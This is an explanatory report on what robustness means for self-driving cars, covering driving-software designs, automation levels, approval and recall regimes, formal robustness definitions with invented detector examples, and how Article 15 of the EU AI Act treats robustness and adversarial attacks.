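# Robustness of autonomous vehicles: what the term means and how to demonstrate it to a regulator

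## How a self-driving car works and how regulators approve one

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving for at least part of a trip, with no person supervising. Engineers call this combination an automated driving system (ADS). Driverless taxis already carry passengers in Phoenix, Los Angeles and several other American cities. Their makers call the technology robust, and public authorities want it to be. The EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence, uses the word, while United Nations rules require makers to show that an ADS poses no unreasonable safety risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). No law yet defines in measurable terms what such a car must withstand.

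To judge a maker's claim that its car is robust, an authority needs to know which performance the maker has in mind, under which changes, and how much of a drop is acceptable. It also needs to know how the software divides up the work of driving, where the maker intends the car to drive, and whether the authority can examine the car before sale or only after something has gone wrong.

### The driving software

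The classical design is a chain of modules. The first, localisation, finds the car's position and orientation on a digital map that already contains lanes, crossings and traffic lights. Perception then uses data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) to identify vehicles, pedestrians and drivable road, and to estimate how fast each object is moving. Prediction estimates how those objects will move over the next few seconds, which is hard because other people react to the car as well as to each other. Planning selects a feasible, smooth and legal path and speed. Control turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands, and keeps correcting any deviation from it.

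Some stages of this chain use machine learning more than others. In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing it out as rules. Fernández Llorca and colleagues (2025), in a review of how to test AI in vehicles, find that AI dominates localisation, perception (in which they include prediction) and planning, and matters somewhat less in control. Localisation used to work without machine learning but now increasingly uses it.

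An examiner can check a modular driving system by comparing each module's output with the truth. For example, the software may have reported four pedestrians when there were five. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, add that engineers can debug, improve or replace one module at a time. But a system can drive badly even if every module scores well. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that developers often tune perception to detection scores that are only weakly related to planning, and that earlier modules may drop useful information when they simplify the scene for the planner.

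Developers address that problem with end-to-end designs, in which one learned system turns sensor data into steering and acceleration, or into a path to follow. They train the whole system together for the final driving task. Tesla moved its Full Self-Driving software to this design with version 12 in 2024, replacing thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, explained the change in a talk quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. He said the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but putting human values into code had proved very difficult.

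Developers commonly train such a system in two stages. In the first, the network learns to copy recorded human driving. It then drives naturally and competently in ordinary conditions, but a small mistake can put the car in a situation that a good driver would have avoided. The training data contain few examples of how to recover from there, so the next mistake is likely to be larger. The second stage uses reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes such as wide safety margins, and concentrates on rare and dangerous situations, many of them simulated. Nebot and Berrio Perez expect this stage to make the system drive better than humans, though they concede that the gains depend on how well developers design the rewards and how realistic the simulator is.

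The label "end-to-end" does not reliably describe the software in a given car. Guan and colleagues note that many systems sold or published under that name keep structured intermediate results, such as maps of occupied space or lists of objects. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving project, uses a mixed design. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) says that engineers train the model end to end but also have it produce explicit objects and road elements, and that a separate onboard layer checks each path the model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) says that this layer tests paths against physical limits and traffic laws. It also describes the layer as "AI-based", so the layer itself presumably needs evidence that it works.

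Waymo also says that it tried pure end-to-end systems and that they did not meet its safety bar. Its post gives no figures comparing the two designs, and the company has an interest in making the claim. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) observes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would reward its long head start over Tesla, Wayve and Waabi. Whoever is right about safety, the two designs differ in the evidence a maker can offer. An authority can ask how often a system that outputs explicit objects misses a cyclist at dusk, but if a system outputs only steering commands, the authority can do little except watch it drive.

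### Levels of automation, and where a car may drive

Regulations and marketing both use a scale of six levels from SAE International, an engineering standards body. At Level 0 the person drives, perhaps with warnings or automatic emergency braking, which SAE doesn't count as driving automation because it acts only briefly. Level 1 gives sustained help with either steering or speed, and Level 2 with both, while the driver watches the road. At Level 3 the system drives by itself in limited conditions, but a person must take over when prompted. Level 4, which includes driverless taxis, needs nobody to take over as long as the car stays within its limits. No one sells a Level 5 system, which would work everywhere.

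Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and an automated driving system (ADS) begins at Level 3. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to whichever feature is switched on, based on the roles its designer intended for the person and the system. The level doesn't depend on how well either performs, so a high level is no evidence of quality. Tesla's supervised product can handle a whole city trip, but it counts as assistance because the driver has to watch throughout and remains responsible. The industry calls such products "Level 2++", and they are gaining ground. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes-Benz chose one for the American version of its 2026 S-Class in place of an updated Level 3 system. The distinction matters to a regulator because the maker of an assistance system can argue that an attentive driver will catch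 the hazards it misses, though drivers may not stay attentive, while the maker of a Level 4 system has to show that the system can deal with those hazards itself.

Every ADS below Level 5 has an operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions its maker designed it to work in. An incident in 2026 shows why the ODD matters. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo narrowed the ODD for all 3,791 affected vehicles, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads where and when flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall report (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026).

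The car detected the water but responded wrongly, so it might well have passed a test of perception alone. Waymo's quick fix was to remove floods from the car's domain, the set of conditions it was supposed to meet, which left the car no better at handling them. That was sensible, but it means a claim of robustness has no fixed meaning until the maker has written down the domain, because almost any car can look robust in a narrow enough one.

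Conditions can also change in the middle of a trip, or a sensor can fail. The ADS then has to bring the car into a state in which it can wait without much danger, usually stopped out of the way of traffic. Engineers have long called this a minimal risk condition, though the 2026 UN rules use "mitigated" instead of "minimal". A Level 3 system first prompts the person to take over and brings the car into this state if nobody responds, while a Level 4 system must manage without a person. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example in the fast lane of a motorway or on a level crossing. In April 2026, SAE pointed out in a comment on the UN draft, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that the text did not define an unsafe place to stop. A maker could therefore report that its car always reaches the safe state without showing that the places where it stops are safe.

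### Approval before sale, recall after it

Whether an authority reviews any of this before the vehicle reaches the public depends on the country. In the European Union, a maker needs type approval, which is permission from a public authority to sell a vehicle type. *Harmonization of conditions for approval*, a guide from the German car industry association VDA, explains that an independent test institution examines the vehicle and writes a report, which the authority uses to make its decision. Japan also approves vehicle types before sale. Under a 1958 UN agreement, participating countries accept one another's approvals for the regulations they share, so approval from one authority can let a maker sell in many countries.

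Mercedes-Benz wanted to raise the top speed of Drive Pilot, its Level 3 system for German motorways, from 60 to 95 km/h. The change needed only new software, but heise's *Autonomous driving* reports that the Federal Motor Transport Authority still had to approve it before the faster version went on sale in early 2025. After approval, the Commission and the member states can still take production vehicles and retest them, and each member state keeps the right to regulate how driverless cars operate in its own traffic.

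In the United States, by contrast, makers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards and can then sell them without prior approval, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Comparative Overview EU-US Vehicle Standards*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the standards. Once vehicles are on sale, it can investigate them, which generally takes 4 to 18 months, and require a recall if it finds a breach of a standard, a defect or an unreasonable safety risk. States add their own rules, which vary widely.

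According to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026), most Level 4 cars have kept their steering wheels and pedals, so they comply with standards written for human drivers. None of those standards tests how the automated driving system drives. A maker that wants to leave out the controls can apply for an exemption covering up to 2,500 vehicles a year, and NHTSA has granted one to the robotaxi company Zoox. The agency's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, also set out a three-year, $5 million project to speed up work on the first performance standards for automated vehicles.

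The word "standard" has two main meanings here. An American federal motor vehicle safety standard is binding law, and nobody may sell a vehicle that fails it. The statute, as PolicyRisk summarises it, also requires such standards to be "stated in objective terms", so NHTSA could not simply order cars to be robust but would have to specify what to measure. In other contexts, a technical standard is usually a document that experts agree on in a private or semi-public body, and it binds nobody until a law or contract refers to it. SAE's scale of levels, a recommended practice, is an example. The EU's harmonised standards fall in between. Once the EU cites one in its Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law, and anyone who disagrees must rebut that presumption.

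### Why a learned component is harder to test than a brake

Vehicle approval developed around parts such as brakes. In 2026 NHTSA dropped the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that only an ADS can drive, but it kept the rules on stopping distance, as J. J. Keller's *Commonsense update to AV brake pedal requirements* (2026) notes. NHTSA could keep those rules because the required performance is easy to specify and doesn't depend on who or what applies the brakes.

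Physics also makes braking easier to test. At a constant deceleration *a*, a car travelling at speed *v* stops within a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). At 8 metres per second squared, that is about 12 metres from 50 km/h and 48 metres from 100 km/h. An engineer who has measured both can be fairly confident about 70 km/h without testing it, because stopping distance changes smoothly with speed. Worn brake pads and wet roads change this distance in ways that engineers understand and can test separately.

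Nobody can write a complete specification for the software that recognises pedestrians, because nobody can list every combination of clothing, posture, light and background in which a pedestrian may appear, let alone the corresponding pixel values. Developers instead train the software on examples, and its behaviour depends on that data. The Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's research service, describes the road environment as an uncountable number of situations that the data sets capture only in part. The brief also warns that much of the development takes place in the United States and China, and that systems trained there may have had few examples of narrow European streets or multilingual signs.

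Engineers have no formula for predicting how a car will behave in situations that fall between the ones they tested. In 2020 a car in Taiwan with its driver assistance switched on hit a truck lying on its side across a motorway. Early analyses suggested that the cameras may have mistaken the truck's white roof for an overexposed patch of the image. Detecting a thousand upright trucks correctly in tests would not have revealed such a fault, and an engineer reading through the network's internal numbers would probably not have found it.

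Older approval tests cover a handful of fixed conditions that are published in advance. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a maker could tune a system to recognise the standard test dummies while it still misses pedestrians who dress or look different. Newer rules for automated driving therefore set requirements over a range of operating conditions and leave the choice of test cases open, which removes the incentive to tune a system to known tests. The authority must then decide how many cases are enough, and Congressional Research Service analysts find no agreed method for assessing systems from Level 2 to Level 4.

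A self-driving car's software continues to change after the car is on the road. In April and May 2026, several Waymo cars drove into closed construction zones on freeways around Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to the system failing to recognise the zone, giving too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. The first is a perception fault and the second is a planning fault. Waymo restricted freeway driving, began sending out new software on 16 June, and had it on every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

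Fast software updates are good for road safety, but they make it harder to collect evidence that stays current. A brake's design stays the same for years, so its test results remain useful. Retraining a neural network shifts many of its internal numbers at once, and a change meant for construction zones can alter what the car does somewhere else, so developers rerun old tests after each update. Miles driven without a crash are also weaker evidence when some were driven by earlier versions of the software, which may have driven differently. If an authority had spent that spring examining Waymo's freeway driving, its report would have covered software that no driverless Waymo car was still running in July.

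## What "robust" means: which performance, under which changes, within what limit

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), which calls an AI system robust if it can "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". A note adds that the circumstances include hardware failure as well as unfamiliar data.

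A related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, uses "functional correctness" instead of "performance". According to a passage from the standard quoted on arc42, a reference site on software quality, this is because software engineers usually use "performance" to mean speed and efficiency, whereas AI researchers use it to mean how well a system does its task. Robustness concerns performance in the researchers' sense.

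### Why "any circumstances" asks too much

No car can meet the definition literally. Thick enough fog hides a pedestrian from every camera, and a car whose sensors have all failed can't detect anything. Better engineering extends these limits but doesn't remove them.

Systems that learn from examples also face a mathematical limit. To handle new cases, a learning program has to assume something about how they relate to its examples. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no such assumption works in every conceivable world, because a method that beats guessing in some worlds must do worse than guessing in others. In *Beyond generalization*, a philosophical analysis of robustness in machine learning, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) conclude that every model's performance drops under some conditions of use, and that it makes little sense to ask for robustness to everything. For a pedestrian detector,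 such conditions would include a city where most upright figures on the pavement are mannequins and the real people crawl. A car doesn't need to work there, but someone has to decide which cities and conditions matter.

ISO/IEC's procedure is narrower than its definition. The 2021 document has examiners first state their robustness goals and choose what to measure. A draft third part of the series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), repeats the phrase "any circumstances" but requires developers to name the perturbations. A perturbation is a change to a system's inputs, parts or surroundings under which its performance is tested. Developers must also set a pass mark in advance and justify it.

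*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the American standards agency NIST, takes a milder definition from another ISO/IEC document: a robust system maintains its performance "under a variety of circumstances". No system works under all circumstances, but this definition is so weak that almost every system meets it. A vehicle that works only in sunshine and drizzle would qualify.

### The parts of a complete claim

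Freiesleben and Grote supply what both wordings leave out. They treat robustness as a relation, so calling a car "robust" without saying more is an incomplete claim. A complete claim has four parts: a target (what should stay stable, usually performance in use), a modifier (what changes, such as the weather), a domain (the range of changes that count) and a tolerance (how far the target may move). The domain can be narrower than the car's ODD, covering only rain, for example, or it can include conditions outside the ODD if an authority wants to know what happens there.

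The modifier (what changes) can be almost anything that comes before the target (the performance that should stay stable). ISO/IEC's draft mentions an easily forgotten example. Moving a trained network to a chip that calculates with less numerical precision can change the network's outputs, even without any retraining.

Freiesleben and Grote also regard robustness as a causal notion, meaning that a robustness claim is about what would happen if someone changed the modifier. If an examiner finds that a detector does worse on wet recordings from Seattle than on dry ones from Phoenix, the cause may be the rain, the different streets, or the fact that the developer trained the detector in Phoenix. As a remedy, ISO/IEC's draft describes collecting pairs of examples that differ only in the condition under test.

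Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, start from an intuitive definition of robustness, that small changes in the input should cause only small changes in the output. They ask which changes, which output and how small, and reduce the analysis to two questions, "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". The answers depend on what the system is for, and the paper argues for standards that take account of this. In a filter that picks out videos suitable for children, losing some harmless videos is better than letting a harmful one through, while a shop looking for thieves may accept false alarms.

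Recall alone is not enough to judge whether a pedestrian detector is robust. Engineers measure both recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. A detector could keep its recall high in rain by reporting every blur as a person, but its precision would fall, and the car would brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind.

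Once the parts are in place, the claim fits on one line. Let *D* stand for normal conditions, *P*(*D*) for performance in those conditions, *S* for the set of changed conditions, and *t* for the tolerance. The system is robust if

*P*(*D′*) ≥ *P*(*D*) − *t* for every *D′* in *S*.

Freiesleben and Grote's own formula limits the difference between performance before and after the change in either direction, so a system that improved by more than the tolerance would also fail. Only losses matter for safety, so the formula above leaves out improvements.

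### A pedestrian detector in rain

In this invented example, the performance is a detector's recall for pedestrians within 50 metres of the car. Normal conditions are dry daylight, and the changed conditions are daylight rain of up to 20 millimetres an hour, which the examiner tests at three levels. The tolerance is 3 percentage points. Detector A in the table finds 98% of pedestrians in dry conditions, so it has to find at least 95% at every level of rain. It does so in light and moderate rain but finds only 93% in heavy rain, so it isn't robust under the formula.

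| Invented figures | Dry | Light rain | Moderate rain | Heavy rain | Loses 3 points at most? | Always finds 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 98.0% | 97.5% | 96.0% | 93.0% | No | No |
| Detector B | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.5% | No | Yes |
| Detector C | 90.0% | 89.5% | 89.0% | 88.0% | Yes | No |

A test that looks only at the loss in performance can fail a better detector and pass a worse one. Detector B is the best of the three in all weathers, but it fails because it starts high and drops 4 points. C passes despite being the worst in all weathers, because its performance starts too low to drop much. A detector that never found anyone would also pass, since its performance couldn't drop. Freiesleben and Grote recognize this problem and argue that analyzing robustness only makes sense once a model performs well enough in ordinary conditions.

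An authority can avoid the problem by replacing *P*(*D*) − *t* with a fixed floor, here 95%. B then passes and C fails, which is the result most people would want. The floor needs a justification, ideally an argument about how many missed pedestrians the rest of the car can make up for. A floor alone would hide the fact that B misses 0.5% of pedestrians in dry weather and 4.5% in heavy rain, nine times as many. That increase is a warning to anyone considering letting B drive in even heavier rain, so a sensible requirement might set a floor and also have the maker report the loss.

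### "Every", "on average" and "with probability 0.999"

The word "every" makes the formula a worst-case claim. A maker might prefer to promise that performance stays within the tolerance on average. Suppose 80% of rainy hours have light rain, 19% moderate rain and 1% heavy rain. Detector A's average over those hours is then 97.2%, which is above 95%, so it passes.

The maker might instead promise that performance stays within the tolerance with probability 0.999. If the maker counts only rainy hours, detector A fails, because it meets the limit in only 99% of them. But suppose it rains for 5% of driving hours and the maker counts all driving hours. Heavy rain then takes up 0.05% of the time, so the same detector meets the limit in 99.95% of hours and passes. A probability of 0.999 therefore means little unless the maker states which hours it covers.

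Freiesleben and Grote weight every condition in the domain equally, so a model that performs badly under any one of them is not robust. They assign weighting by likelihood to a separate activity, uncertainty quantification, in which a model can get a good result despite a disastrous failure if the conditions that cause it are improbable. They argue this partly because nobody has reliable probabilities for the conditions a model will meet. That seems about right for a truck lying on its side across a motorway, but it is too pessimistic for rain, since weather services have kept records for a long time.

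The worst-case version protects people crossing the road in a downpour, and it needs no weather records. But its result depends on where *S* ends. If the maker of detector A sets the limit at 15 millimetres an hour instead of 20, the detector may well pass. The average and probabilistic versions work better when the range of conditions has no clear edge, and they are closer to the amount of harm an authority should expect. However, they let many easy hours offset a few terrible ones, and a figure calculated from Phoenix's weather is wrong for Bergen. The ISO/IEC draft allows several of these readings. An examiner may limit the drop in performance, the share of test cases that fail, or the probability of a violation. The draft leaves the numbers to the task and context.

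Even the worst-case version contains averages, because *P*(*D′*) is an average over everyone the detector encounters in condition *D′*. Detector B's 95.5% in heavy rain could consist of 97% for adults and 82% for children, with nine adults for every child. If the examiner counts "children in heavy rain" as a separate condition, B falls below the floor. Dividing conditions more finely therefore makes it harder to meet the floor in every condition. ISO/IEC's draft accordingly allows examiners to break test data into regions but calls for them to justify the breakdown. It also requires testing meaningful combinations of perturbations, such as rain at dusk.

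An examiner can't reasonably require a pedestrian detector to give the same answer for every two images that differ by less than some small fixed amount. Someone could fade a woman out of a picture of her crossing a street, in steps smaller than that amount, until the street is empty. A detector that met the requirement would have to give the same answer for each image as for the one before, so it would report a pedestrian in all of them, including the empty street, or in none. Hornischer proves a general form of this result in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (2026), using methods from formal logic.

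The proof doesn't apply where the images fall into clearly separate groups, with no chain of small steps between them. Street scenes probably don't fall into such groups, because fog, distance and half-hidden people create borderline images. Hornischer considers letting the safe margin shrink for these images, but then practically every ordinary neural network would count as robust, however badly trained. Hornischer finds it more promising to require the same answer for most nearby images instead of all of them, but leaves open whether that is good enough. If a regulator ruled that no small change may ever alter the output, the rule would exclude every useful detector, so it has to apply only to clear cases or allow some rate of failure.

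### Accuracy, reliability and other neighbours

ISO/IEC lists robustness, accuracy, reliability, resiliency, safety and security as separate desirable properties. Carmakers and regulators often use these terms interchangeably, so a test result for one property can be mistaken for evidence of another.

Accuracy is closeness to the truth. Detector A is more accurate than detector C in dry weather, but C loses less accuracy in the rain. According to NIST, accuracy and robustness can be in tension. One reason, according to Freiesleben and Grote, is that training a model to resist attacks may prevent it from using some of the patterns that help it with ordinary images.

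In its usual technical sense, generalisation means doing well on new data from the same source as the training data. A detector trained on images from one summer in Phoenix generalises if it does well on other Phoenix images from that summer, but it may still fail in Munich in November. NIST nonetheless treats "robustness" and "generalizability" as synonyms. Some researchers extend "generalisation" to cover data from other sources, but Freiesleben and Grote object that this usage doesn't specify which other sources count or how large a drop in performance is acceptable. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who score robustness by accuracy on changed data are mostly measuring generalisation. Detector C gives this criticism some support, because it scores low but loses little when conditions change. But an authority cares about the pedestrians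 a car misses, so it still needs to measure them.

Reliability means working as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. A lidar that runs for ten thousand hours in the desert without a fault is reliable there, but it may still be useless in fog. Testing its robustness requires changing the conditions, not just running it for longer. Standards differ on whether robustness is separate from reliability, and ISO/IEC 25059 classifies it as a part of reliability.

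NIST describes resilience as the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. Suppose a passing lorry covers a car's front camera with mud, and the car pulls over, washes the lens and drives on five minutes later. The car was resilient because it recovered well, but it wasn't robust to mud because it didn't maintain its performance. ISO/IEC (2024), in a draft standard on resilience, point out that the requirements for a system under adversity can differ from its normal requirements. For a car, the requirement under adversity might be a safe stop. The draft on neural networks makes the distinction between resilience and robustness less clear, because it counts handing control to a human operator as a way of achieving robustness. The examiner then tests whether the system detects in time that it is in conditions it can't handle. This may suit a Level 3 car, but a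 Level 4 car has no human operator to take over.

By the definition NIST uses, a safe system doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. A car that holds 50 km/h in any amount of rain has a robust speed, which makes it dangerous. If a car instead parks at the first drop of rain, it may be safe but useless as a taxi. Here too NIST mixes the terms a little, since it expects a robust system to limit the harm it does in unexpected settings.

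Security means keeping unauthorized people from reading a system's data, altering the system or shutting it down. A car that is very well protected against hackers can still slide out of control in snow. Security and robustness overlap when someone attacks a car by changing what its sensors detect, without breaking into its systems.

### Accidents and attacks

Researchers commonly divide perturbations into natural and adversarial ones. Natural ones arise by themselves, from weather, wear, new camera models or new fashions in clothing. Many of them cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Even a change in the mix of pedestrians can lower the overall detection rate, though the model detects each group as well as before. For example, again with invented figures, if a detector finds 98% of adults and 90% of children, it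 finds 97.6% of all pedestrians on streets where 5% are children, but 94.8% outside a school where 40% are.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The best-known case is a small sticker that makes a model read a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Freiesleben and Grote cite another, a coloured patch that disabled the part of a self-driving system that estimates motion. Many researchers now think such attacks work because models learn any pattern that helps them predict, including patterns that people can't see or make sense of. On this view, an attacker can change those patterns without making the picture look much different to a person. Freiesleben and Grote report that the common defences tend to stop only some kinds of attack.

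The distinction between natural changes and attacks matters when choosing whether a claim should cover every change in *S* or only the average. Rain falls regardless of the detector's weaknesses, so it is reasonable to consider how often each kind of rain occurs. An attacker searches for those weaknesses. Perhaps one in a billion of the stickers that would fit on a stop sign fools the model. A test with random stickers would almost certainly miss it, and the average performance would be excellent, but an attacker could still compute that sticker and print it. Only a worst-case claim is therefore of much use against attacks, and *S* must have a firm limit, such as the largest area a sticker may cover.

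*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) describes resistance to deliberate attacks as, technically, one aspect of cybersecurity. The Act covers such attacks under cybersecurity and unintended faults under robustness, while ISO/IEC's draft counts resistance to both as robustness. A maker who reports that a car is "robust" may therefore have tested it against deliberate attacks, or only against unintended conditions such as bad weather.

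Some changes fit neither description. Freiesleben and Grote discuss shifts caused by a model's own use. If robotaxis always give way, people may learn to step out in front of them without looking, and the cars would then more often meet a behaviour that was rare in their training data. The cars' own behaviour would cause this change, unlike a change in the weather, but nobody would be attacking them.

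### A robust detector and a robust car

The examples so far have concerned a detector, which is one model inside a vehicle. Most robustness research also studies models, but Nolte and colleagues point out that the EU's law sets requirements for whole systems. An authority that approves cars is also concerned with the whole vehicle, and a model's robustness does not guarantee the vehicle's, or vice versa.

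Detector A misses 7% of pedestrians in heavy rain, and a camera delivers many images a second. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of missing the same person in ten consecutive images would be about 3 in a trillion, and the misses would hardly affect the car's driving. If instead the 7% are people in dark raincoats, the detector misses them in every image until the car reaches them. Recall is the same in both cases. The examiner therefore has to find out whether the misses cluster, which tests on unrelated single images can't show. ISO/IEC's draft distinguishes the usual tests, which treat each input as independent, from what it calls a reachability test, which follows a connected sequence of inputs to see whether the system ends up in a state it should avoid.

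A detector can also be robust when the car as a whole is not. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the detector spots her at once in both dry and wet weather. Leaving reaction time aside, the car can stop on a dry road in the 12 metres worked out earlier, but it needs about 19 metres if a wet road limits its braking to 5 metres per second squared. The car therefore hits her in the wet, even though its detector is robust to rain. For the whole car to be robust, it would have had to slow down when the rain began. The Waymo car that drove into the flood had a similar weakness, since it detected the water but responded wrongly.

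In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) considered how to argue that a driverless regional train is safe. They found it impractical to measure the train's robustness as a whole, but feasible to measure its resistance to particular, well-defined conditions. They also warn that pass marks for a single component can create false confidence, because the component's effect on the safety of the whole system may be unclear. They propose that safety engineers, AI specialists and railway experts judge the component's results together and write down why they find them adequate.

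That remedy requires components that produce their own results, and an end-to-end system may not have such components. If it doesn't, the maker and the authority would have to define performance for the vehicle as a whole, for instance as the smallest gap it leaves when passing a pedestrian, and agree on how much smaller that gap may get in the rain.

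## What the EU AI Act calls robustness, and how far it reaches cars

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be robust. High-risk is a legal category for systems that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act doesn't define robustness or set a test or pass mark for it. The requirement doesn't bind carmakers directly, but the European Commission has to take it into account when it writes rules for automated vehicles, so its effect on cars depends on those rules.

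### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The requirement is in Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity together. Lawmakers inserted a paragraph into this article before adopting the Act, and some papers still use the old paragraph numbers. Tamponi and colleagues, for example, cite the duty to withstand errors as 15.3, but it is 15.4 in the final law.

Paragraph 1 of Article 15 requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three "throughout their lifecycle". Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which implies that good ones are still missing. Under paragraph 3, providers must declare a system's accuracy, and the metrics they used, in its instructions. A provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and sells it under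 its own name.

Under paragraph 4, which covers robustness, high-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its surroundings, particularly those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Providers can achieve this through redundancy, such as a second computer that stops the car if the main one fails. Systems that keep learning after sale must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Nolte and colleagues read this rule as applying to models that update themselves while in use, so it may not cover a robotaxi model that engineers retrain at headquarters and send out as an update. Nolte and colleagues think paragraph 1 could still oblige the provider to deal with a loop that harms accuracy.

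Paragraph 5 requires a system to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The attacks it lists include tampering with training data or the trained model, adversarial examples, and attempts to extract confidential information.

Recital 75 explains the purpose of the robustness requirement. Recitals aren't strictly binding, but the EU's Court of Justice gives them a lot of weight. This one adds "unexpected situations" to the errors, faults and inconsistencies of paragraph 4. It also suggests that a system should be able to interrupt its operation safely when something is wrong or when it is "outside certain predetermined boundaries". For a car, those boundaries look much like the operational design domain (ODD), and the interruption like the stop a Level 4 car makes when it can't continue.

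It isn't obvious that these words cover heavy rain. Rain is not an error, a fault or an inconsistency in the ordinary sense, and in Bergen it is not unexpected either. An authority could answer that the error is the detector's misreading of a wet street, but then paragraph 4 covers every mistake a system can make. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*. They split Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and had four AI engineers and researchers classify them. Only 27 dealt mainly with risks specific to AI, while the rest concerned procedures and documents. From Article 15 they derived separate entries for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and other attacks, but only one general entry for "lack of robustness". They found no explicit mention of distribution shift, which would include rain for a detector trained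 in sunny weather. All four raters worked for the same institution and none was chosen for legal expertise, so a court might classify some requirements differently, but the text of Article 15 plainly lists attacks in detail and describes robustness vaguely.

As the previous section explained, a complete robustness claim must specify the performance being measured, a kind of change, a range of changes and a tolerance. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose and loosely names some kinds of change, but it doesn't specify the range or the tolerance. Article 15 therefore doesn't settle whether a detector that finds 93% of pedestrians in heavy rain is good enough.

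The Act seems to set two different levels, "appropriate" in paragraph 1 and "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4. Nolte and colleagues reconcile them by treating paragraph 1 as the general principle and paragraph 4 as its application to robustness. Taken literally, "as possible" has no upper end, since a maker can always add another sensor. Other articles limit it by requiring providers to consider the system's purpose and the state of the art, and by letting them leave some risk in place if it is acceptable. Providers must also review the level regularly, so a design that was robust enough in 2028 might fall short in 2032 even if it performed as well as before.

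Nolte and colleagues identify four problems that will make Article 15 hard to apply. The article separates robustness from cybersecurity in a way that doesn't match other laws or engineers' usage. Its requirements apply to whole systems, while researchers mostly test models. The role of accuracy in measuring robustness is unclear, and the terms "lifecycle" and "consistent" are undefined.

### A stop sign under snow, and one with a sticker

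Paragraph 4 applies when a car's camera can't read a stop sign for an accidental reason, such as snow covering it, and paragraph 5 applies when the cause is deliberate, such as a sticker put on the sign to mislead cars. This roughly matches researchers' distinction between natural and adversarial changes, although paragraph 5 also covers attacks that have little to do with misreading signs, such as stealing a model.

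The required level of protection differs too. The car must be as resilient as possible to snow, while the measures protecting it against the sticker must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness requirement is stricter, and suggest that this is because accidental causes are mostly within the provider's control. That reasoning fits a software bug better than a stop sign, because a carmaker controls neither the weather nor vandals, although it can keep its cars off snowy roads.

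The division also depends on intent. Paragraph 5 arguably doesn't apply when a teenager decorates a stop sign with a band's logo without meaning to affect any car, but it does apply when someone puts the same logo in the same place hoping to cause a crash. A person who packs snow onto the sign to annoy a robotaxi company is also an attacker. The camera may record the same image in all these cases, and the car has to stop in all of them.

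For testing, whether the person who altered the sign searched for the model's weaknesses matters more than whether they meant harm. An examiner can sample snow, dirt and ordinary stickers and measure how often the car fails, but has to search for stickers computed to fool the model, as an attacker would. The Act treats a crude sticker placed in malice as a cybersecurity matter, but it is better tested by sampling, as snow is.

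The Act's division also conflicts with an older law. The EU Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyberthreat as any circumstance, event or action that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm network and information systems or their users. This includes accidents as well as attacks, and is so broad that snow on a stop sign might count. Nolte and colleagues point out that the AI Act nonetheless relies on the older law by presuming that a system certified under it meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Such a certificate could contain evidence about accidental failures, but the AI Act classes those failures under robustness, which the presumption does not cover.

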